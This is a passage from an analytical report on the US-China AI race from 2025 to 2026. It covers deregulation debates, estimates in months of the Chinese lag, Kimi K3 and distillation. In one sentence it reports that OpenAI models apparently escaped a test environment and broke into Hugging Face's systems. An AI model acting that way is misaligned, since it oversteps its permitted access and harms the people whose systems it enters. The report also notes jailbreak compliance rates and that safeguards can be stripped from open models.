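On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He acknowledged that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to Hodges's *Vance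 Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

OpenAI and Google made a similar case. In March, OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both submissions.

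Before releasing its first reasoning model, o1-preview, OpenAI told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to a July 2025 report in The Washington Times. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, so the estimate was about right, but R1 still surprised many national security officials.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. In June, the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", a remark quoted a year later in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan set "dominance" as the goal and called for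 removing red tape and other barriers to innovation.

### Three ways to go faster

The calls to speed up combined three policies that affect the lead differently. One was to build more data centres and power plants. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI, supported this soon after R1's release. He told Fox News, in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, that the US was three to six months ahead and that there were "still great advantages to having a lot of chips". More chips would lengthen the lead or at least slow its decline, and a country can build them without dropping any safety tests. But faster construction also means the first dangerous system arrives sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for it.

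Another policy was to release more open models. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, argued that R1 had exposed two American weaknesses, but denied that it showed the chip controls had failed. Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models as open weights, and in 2024 Congress had nearly given the Commerce Department the power to ban such releases. Ball argued that open models would spread American influence, help researchers study safety and serve businesses that cannot send their data to an outside company. He accepted that anyone could remove the models' safeguards, and thought the balance of benefits and risks might change once models could carry out something like a large autonomous cyberattack.

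Open models can increase American influence, but they can also shorten the American lead because Chinese developers can download them. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, as Arbel and Tokson point out.

The second weakness Ball saw was regulation. Analysts expected state legislatures to consider up to a thousand AI bills in 2025, and Ball feared a patchwork of vague and conflicting laws. His main examples were "algorithmic discrimination" bills, which would impose paperwork on companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring. He did not blame safety testing for DeepSeek's success. Removing rules speeds up AI development only as much as the rules had slowed it. Few of the laws that worried him dealt with the loss of control that a safety margin is supposed to prevent.

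### A lead that must always grow

Aschenbrenner wanted the US to have a long lead so that it could give up part of that lead. Many people who wanted to speed up treated any reduction in the lead as a loss. In autumn 2025, *America Is Winning the AI Race*, an essay in The American Mind, concluded that "the only safe margin is a widening one" and that "anything short of dominance is defeat". The essay is careless with facts (it credits Nvidia with DeepSeek's R1 paper), but it states a common idea unusually clearly.

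If the US must never let its lead shrink, it can't use any of that lead for safety. The reserve in the earlier formula for the usable margin then equals the whole lead, so the margin is zero whether the US is two months or ten years ahead.

A leader has a little room for caution if it is also faster than its rival. If American developers progressed one and a half times as fast as Chinese developers, they could stop work for almost four months of every year and their lead would still grow. But people who warn that China is catching up believe that American developers are slower, so by their own account the US has no such room.

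Sacks's estimates show that the length of the lead mattered little to the conclusion. In January 2025 he put it at three to six months. In June 2026 he put it at six to nine months, but still warned that "every month counts" and that an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration could cause the US to lose the race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. With a reserve of one month and no losses, a six-to-nine-month lead would leave five to eight months for safety.

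Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stated the new priority most directly when he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems. He said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report. Aschenbrenner's argument depended on treating imperfect alignment as the bigger risk, at least at the critical moment.

There is a serious case for Hegseth's ranking. If China got the most powerful AI first, American caution would have protected nobody, because the dangerous system would be Chinese. Vance said that an American pause could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A leader can also set rules for others, and the Action Plan claimed that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. The American Mind's essayist adds that Chinese secrecy makes it hard to measure the lead, which is a good reason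 to keep a large one.

An example with assumed numbers shows when this case succeeds. Suppose the only good outcome is an American victory without a disaster. If the US races at full speed, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 20 per cent chance of disaster, so the chance of a good outcome is 64 per cent. Suppose also that a six-month delay would halve the risk of disaster to 10 per cent.

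| Choice | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Delay with a short lead | 65% | 10% | 58.5% |
| Delay with a long lead | 75% | 10% | 67.5% |

With the short lead, the delay loses more than it gains, so people who wanted to speed up had a reasonable answer to anyone who proposed a long unilateral pause in 2025. But the delay becomes worthwhile when the lead is long. The example therefore supports building a lead to use later, as Aschenbrenner planned, but not the view that the lead must always widen.

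The claim about setting the rules has a similar problem. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, summarises the policy as "win first, tidy up later". Aschenbrenner thought the tidying should happen at the start of the intelligence explosion. The Action Plan compared AI to the space race, which ended with a landing on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson reply that competition in AI has no such finish line. Without one, the leader never reaches the point where it is supposed to become careful.

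### Would safety rules lose the race?

The case for removing rules also depends on the rules being expensive. Scott Alexander estimated their cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill that Ball had proposed. All three have similar requirements for the largest developers, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and reporting dangerous results to the government.

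Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and that similar work might cost a company $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location tracking for chips.

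He then compared this cost with the US advantage in compute over China, which he put at tenfold. If safety rules add 2 per cent to the cost of training, the US can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. The formula from the discussion of chip controls converts these ratios into time, assuming that the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year.

| Case | US compute advantage | Lead | Time lost |
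|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 10 times | 19.9 months | none |
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 19.8 months | 5 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 19.1 months | 25 days |
| Rules double training costs | 5 times | 13.9 months | 6 months |
| US sells advanced chips to China | 2 times | 6 months | 14 months |

Under this formula, a 2 per cent cost takes five days off the lead whatever the initial compute advantage. Alexander's conclusion is therefore more robust than his tenfold figure, which counts all the compute in each country rather than what a single developer can use. The last row uses a projection he cites from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Alexander found it odd that Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of the race with China, had also worked to loosen the chip controls.

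Alexander's percentages are less certain than his conclusion suggests, because they depend on the size of the training budget. If a run costs $1 billion, $25 million of tests would add 2.5 per cent, and the tenfold allowance for staff and delay would raise that to 25 per cent, setting the developer back nearly two months. The same rules would barely affect a developer that spends tens of billions, which is one reason for legislators to apply them only to the largest companies.

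The estimate also covers only rules that require disclosure and testing, while Sacks was objecting to a system in which companies need the government's permission to release a model. If each approval took three months, American customers and the American military would get every model three months later, and a compute advantage would not shorten that delay. The developer could train its next model in the meantime, so its research lead would shrink by much less. Alexander's figures do not show whether requiring approval would be worth the delay.

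Alexander did accept that some regulation could damage the American position. He expected China to compete mainly by using AI widely in factories, weapons and public services, and he thought Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of law Ball had criticised in January 2025, could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI at all. Ball and Alexander largely agreed on this, and neither thought that tests for catastrophic risk were what held American companies back.

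Alexander even thought safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, which should make theft harder, and location tracking would make chips harder to smuggle. A modest law might also prevent a small disaster that would lead to much harsher laws. These effects are plausible, but he doesn't measure them.

### Can speed produce a lasting lead?

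Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that the US is in a race and should win it. Abiri also accepts the goal of national security, but argues that deregulation fails to achieve it. Supporters of deregulation must believe that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules are costly enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

His evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed quickly. On Chatbot Arena, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Over the same period, the US had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment.

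These figures exaggerate the change. Gaps on a test shrink automatically as the best models approach full marks, and a leaderboard percentage does not measure how many months apart two models are. Abiri also repeats the comparison between V3's $6 million and American training costs, with a caveat about DeepSeek's other spending. Still, his evidence and the estimates in months both show the gap narrowing.

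His argument about the cost of rules relies partly on a review of environmental regulation, which found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. Car factories are only a rough guide to AI laboratories, but some AI investors have made a similar point about uncertainty. In June 2026, when the administration was deciding case by case who could use the most powerful models, investors and executives told Axios that they would prefer clear rules (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

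Rapid copying also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, since a lead that disappears in months leaves little time for safety work. But it weakens the case for speed more. Suppose Chinese developers could only copy, and took six months to do it. If American developers doubled their pace, they would still be six months ahead, and both countries would reach dangerous systems in half the time. If the Americans stopped for a year, Chinese developers would catch up and then have nothing left to copy.

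V3 showed that Chinese engineers can also do original work, so China could overtake a leader that paused for long enough. It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from copying. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They also argue that OpenAI helped its rivals merely by releasing o1, because the release proved that o1's approach worked. The more Chinese progress depends on such help, the less the US gains by hurrying and the less it risks by slowing down.

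Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. Western companies still lead in the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US still leads in stealth aircraft, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They therefore think that chips, data centres and electricity offer a better route to a lasting lead than weaker regulation does. This supports the part of the acceleration policy that Sacks defended after R1 and undermines the part that removed safety rules.

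The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is an AI that improves itself. If each improvement made the next one faster, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and copying would be too slow to matter. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this. They also say it would be reckless to deploy a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, whoever built it first.

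debatearguments, a newsletter for competitive debaters, accuses supporters of acceleration of contradicting themselves, because they use rapid copying to describe the present and a permanent lead to justify the policy. The charge is too strong. Someone can believe that copying keeps the lead short today and that self-improving AI will end that pattern later. Aschenbrenner believed roughly this. But he concluded that the US would need time for safety at exactly that point, and someone who treats every month of the lead as untouchable has ruled it out.

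### The argument returns with Kimi K3

By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had become more interested in safety. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by CAISI, the renamed safety institute. Around the beginning of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for companies to share certain advanced models before release. Anthropic then proposed a much stronger system in which the government could block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests and fine the developer in proportion to its global revenue.

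On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones on several tests, and promised to publish its weights within days. Sacks, who was no longer AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, called the result "concerning" on X the next day and complained of data-centre bans, state regulations and proposals for federal approval of frontier models. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way" and otherwise leave developers alone, "or we'll watch our lead evaporate", according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*.

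K3 is poor evidence that regulation was causing the US to lose its lead. The federal government had been removing AI rules since January 2025, the June order was voluntary, and Anthropic's plan was only a proposal. New York's governor had just paused permits for new data centres, but that could not have slowed any existing model. Sacks could reply that heavier rules would have made the gap smaller still, and that he was warning about the future, but his post did not identify any American model that a safety rule had delayed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, had made the same objection to another of Sacks's posts. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason.

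Chinese developers also have to follow rules. Abiri notes that in 2023 China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services so that its industry could grow, but kept mandatory security assessments and political controls on content. These rules show that a company can work under government review and still come close to the frontier, though they are not designed to prevent a loss of control over AI.

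K3 also divided the people who had wanted to speed up. According to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026), Ball, who had moved to OpenAI after advising Trump, called open-weight models "decelerationist" because cheap alternatives discourage investment in data centres. He suggested the administration's best move would be to create legal uncertainty around Chinese models so that businesses avoided them, though he later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation. Sacks called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

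In January 2025, people could favour more data centres, more open models and fewer rules at the same time. By July 2026, the companies paying for the data centres were losing revenue to open models, and one proposed remedy was a new kind of regulation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sanctions on Chinese developers were "on the table". A group of 179 start-ups and founders asked the government not to ban foreign models, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a separate letter defending open ones, according to Thorbecke, in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*.

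Sacks also blamed safety measures inside American models. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness" and criticised Anthropic in particular. His complaint conflated political bias with the refusals that developers train into models to prevent misuse. In the same weeks, OpenAI's models reportedly caused a more serious problem by escaping from a test environment and breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The CSIS podcast *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"* covered those reports alongside K3.

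American regulators could do little about K3, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but they could at least study it. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to evaluate Chinese frontier models, but the centre's director resigned in July after three months in the job. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department, calling the vacancy dangerous given the pace of developments in both countries and describing wider instability at the centre (Khanna, 2026). CAISI had an acting director at the time, and the department did not nominate a permanent one until weeks later.

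## How far behind the US have Chinese models been since 2025?

The estimates from early 2025 put China 3 to 12 months behind, based on a handful of test results and a good deal of judgement. Several organisations have since measured the gap repeatedly. Most of their estimates fall between four and nine months, though a few are only weeks, and two measurements of the same model on the same day can differ by a factor of three. Much of the disagreement comes from how people convert test scores into months.

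### Turning scores into months

In principle, the lag is the time between an American model first reaching a given score and the best Chinese model matching it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measures models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. A statistical method gives each benchmark a difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the capability score for each model that best predicts all its results. A model doesn't have to be run on every benchmark, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each one should count.

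Companies release models only every few months, however, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. R1 scored 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.4, released in September 2024) and the full o1 (142.3, released that December). R1 was 1.5 months behind counting from o1, the first American model to score higher, or 4.3 months behind counting from o1-mini, the best American model that R1 had passed.

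Epoch AI's figures fit the longer count. Epoch puts the gap in May 2024 at 14 months because a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 that month, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch also treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The table applies both counts to one edition of the index, with data to December 2025.

| Chinese model | Score | Last US leader below it | First US model above it | Months behind |
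|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | o1-mini (136.4), 12 September 2024 | o1 (142.3), 5 December 2024 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0), 25 March 2025 | o3 (146.8), 16 April 2025 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | the same | the same | 6.7 to 7.4 |

Qwen3 Thinking was as close to the frontier in July as R1 had been in January. But between July and December, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot released five models that all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. None of the five came within a point of o3, so by the end of December the gap had grown to about nine months.

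Any gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. By the longer count, it was 4.3 months when DeepSeek released R1 and 8.4 months by late May. It fell to 5.7 when DeepSeek released an improved R1, climbed to 7.6, fell to 4.0 with Qwen3 Thinking and climbed again. A gap measured on the day of a big Chinese release will nearly always be small. Over the whole period from 2023, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

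The scores are uncertain and subject to revision, so differences of a month or two between estimates mean very little. R1's range was 136.9 to 141.2 and o1's was 140.0 to 143.9, so the two models may have been equal, in which case R1 was only 1.5 months behind. In a later edition, Epoch AI scored DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, at 146.5 and o3 at 147.3. By the one-point rule, V3.2 had caught up with o3, although no Chinese model had done so in the earlier edition.

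### The government tests

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, first measured DeepSeek's models in September 2025, comparing R1, the improved R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1 did. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". On Epoch's index, the gap was about six months at the time.

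In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US. CAISI used a statistical approach similar to Epoch's across nine benchmarks in five fields, weighting each field equally. Two of the benchmarks were private, which makes it hard for developers to train on the questions.

V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solved half the time.

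DeepSeek had reported that V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI thought it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The six-month difference between these estimates comes from the choice of tests, as CAISI's own results show.

| Test | Type | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 92% | 97% |
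| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | private | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | built by CAISI | 46% | 32% |

Chinese models may be better at mathematics than at hacking, which would explain part of this pattern. But V4 trailed by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, and by 16 on PortBench, a private one. The larger gap on the private test suggests that DeepSeek tuned the model to well-known tests, or that some of the public questions leaked into its training data.

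CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, which is a reason to check its work, but its method holds up fairly well. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. Epoch's index also shows a similar gap for the same month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (then 8.4 months old) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (then 5.0 months old).

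The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller gap. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, in July 2026 it judged V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable to closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. One technology executive told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon vanish, but two overlapping ranges are too little evidence for that. They are consistent with either a modest narrowing or a gap that happened to be at a low point of its cycle in mid-2026.

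Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but it compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so this is close to a comparison of Chinese and American models. The four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. American models had improved quickly, so a four-month lag left Chinese models further behind than it sounds.

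### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the strongest evidence since R1 that the gap was closing. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as V3. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also came first on a leaderboard where people vote on web pages designed by models.

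Many people concluded that China had caught up. American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that put China six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarised his report under a headline that put the gap at a couple of weeks.

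In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) made the most detailed attempt to work out the gap, applying the same arithmetic to two indexes.

| Index | Months behind, from neighbouring US models | Months behind, from fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 | 2.9 |
| ECI (the blogger's estimate for K3: 155.5) | 4.4 to 5.3 | 6.1 |

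Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. The ECI estimate included very hard mathematics, where K3 is weak. K3 scored about 39 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level problems, while some American models scored close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

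The larger figure better reflects general capability, although the blogger had to estimate K3's score from early results, with a plausible range of about 154 to 158. The larger figure also agrees with Ball's impression that K3 matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026 in long coding sessions, which would put K3 3.5 to 6.5 months behind.

Moonshot's own comparison has the same weakness as DeepSeek's. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested cyber skills or advanced mathematics.

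The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and asked it to build working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

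In a simulated break-in to a company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. The institutes did not estimate the gap in months, and they called their results preliminary.

Two months later, in September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and kept it from general release because of the danger. The committee concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.

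The claim is about one kind of task and comes from an unnamed competitor, so it is weak evidence about the general gap. It may still be the figure that matters most to someone worried about cyberattacks, since anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

K3's general ranking, by contrast, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after new releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. He cited Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Mozilla's estimate of three to six months.

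### Leaderboards that show almost no gap

Some measurements from the same period point to near parity. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on LiveBench, another public benchmark. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 15 per cent early in 2026 and by 9 per cent in May. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the gap was 3 per cent, with the best Chinese model scoring 81.1 and the best American one 83.4. The Korea Times cited a report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI as one of several suggesting that China was erasing the American lead in 2026.

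Like the percentages that Abiri cited, these gaps shrink automatically as models approach full marks. Suppose the leader always has twice the follower's odds of solving a problem. When the leader solves 50 per cent of problems, the follower solves 33 per cent, and the gap is 17 points. When the leader solves 80 per cent, the follower solves 67 per cent, and the gap is 13 points. When the leader solves 95 per cent, the follower solves just over 90 per cent, and the gap is under five points, although the leader still has twice the follower's odds.

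This cannot explain all of Bloomberg's result, because a fall from 15 per cent to 3 per cent in under a year is steep, and V4.1 Flash was clearly a strong model. But it ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 models on the list were Chinese. A small difference in scores near the top of a crowded leaderboard can also mean a lag of months, since several American models may have scores within those few points.

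### What the measurements leave out

Every estimate so far compares released models, so it leaves out the capabilities that American companies keep private, which Heim and Huang warned about in 2025. By Epoch's estimate, Chinese models were about nine months behind at the end of 2025, but they had still not matched o3, which OpenAI had announced more than twelve months earlier. The twelve-month figure is rough because the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 may have differed from the one it announced.

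Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its public announcement. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at about 161 and, by extending the trend of Chinese models, projected that they would reach that level around 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after the announcement and more than a year after staff got access.

This calculation estimates how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, whereas the usual estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The first figure is the relevant one for a country deciding whether it can pause, but it is a forecast based on a trend line that a single good release can change. Z.ai seems to have taken about five months to match Mythos Preview in cyber skills.

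The measurements also leave out how many copies of a model a country can run. K3 probably needs more compute than the American models it matches. Ball called it "very token hungry", and it cost an average of $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind thought a small laboratory with good judgement could train a frontier model even if it "can't afford to serve one".

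As Lintz argued, the number of copies would matter most once AI systems began doing AI research. In July 2026 Chinese companies could still run more copies by renting chips abroad.

Release dates can understate the lag when American companies spend longer on safety testing. If an American company spends a month testing a finished model and a Chinese company does not, the gap between their release dates will be a month shorter than the gap between the dates they finished the models. In 2025 NIST reported that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The difference suggests that American companies put more effort into preventing misuse, though it does not show how much time this took.

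### How much of the gap did distillation close?

A developer can distil a rival's model without stealing it. It sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the rival's model grade its own model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's outputs to train smaller ones. The American companies object when rivals distil theirs, because they forbid it and because the rival avoids much of the cost of discovery.

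OpenAI published no evidence when it accused DeepSeek in January 2025, but Anthropic was more specific in February 2026. According to PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026), Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported, using hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic believed Moonshot was after Claude's skills in agentic reasoning, coding and computer vision.

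On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models. In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depended on such extraction.

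Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, according to Ahmed, and neither side has published the training data that would settle the matter. The committees' report gives good reason to think that distillation happened on a large scale, but its firmest evidence is about how Americans use Chinese models. The companies that handed over documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and they have no special knowledge of how Chinese companies train their models.

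Distillation could do a great deal for the final stages of training, which teach a model to reason and to work as an agent, but almost nothing for the large base model. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained about 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.05 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. That is negligible as general training data. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in one of the last stages of R1's training, less than a quarter of the number of Moonshot's exchanges.

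Researchers who looked at K3 came to a similar view. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought its results were "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a great deal of compute and engineering, which a developer can't get by copying another model's outputs.

scaling01 tried to date the effect. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since roughly August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain that, but so could the ease of following a known path, training aimed at the skills that the index rewards, or luck, and the blogger did not think much of the estimate.

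If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, a crackdown should widen the gap. The gap did seem to widen in the autumn of 2026, while American companies and agencies were trying to stop distillation. But the companies were also releasing stronger models and the agencies were tightening the chip rules, so nobody can yet say which of these caused the change.

### Did DeepSeek narrow the gap?

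Following one index over the whole period is the best way to measure the gap. The table adds two points to the earlier calculations, and each row uses a single edition of the ECI.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | the first to pass GPT-4 | 14 |
| September 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | about 4 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 3.3 to 4.0 |
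| End of December 2025 | no improvement since July | 8.5 to 9.2 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 to 8.4 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (estimated score) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 (reported by Ahmed) | 6 to 7 |

The large fall in the gap came in 2024, before DeepSeek was widely known outside the field. Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.3 that September, just above the GPT-4o that OpenAI had released four months earlier. The four-month estimate is uncertain because the plausible range for Qwen's score is wide and Google had announced a better model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February. Counting from that announcement makes the gap seven months. Both figures are far below 14 months, and further below the two years that Schmidt and Tsai had suggested that spring.

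R1 was therefore released when the gap was at a low point, after most of it had already closed. Since then the gap has ranged from about four to nine months, with no steady trend. The British figures, and later K3, are the best evidence of a further lasting decline. The end of 2025 and the autumn of 2026 are evidence against it, because in both periods American companies pulled away again within months.

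So DeepSeek mainly corrected a mistaken belief, but the gap was unusually small at the time and the correction went too far. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks many people are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators have said throughout that China was catching up or about to win.

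A Chinese model that stayed level with the best American models through their next round of releases would be something new. R1 did not, because OpenAI released o3 less than three months later, and K3 fell six places in about two months.

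## What safety work can a lead of a few months buy?

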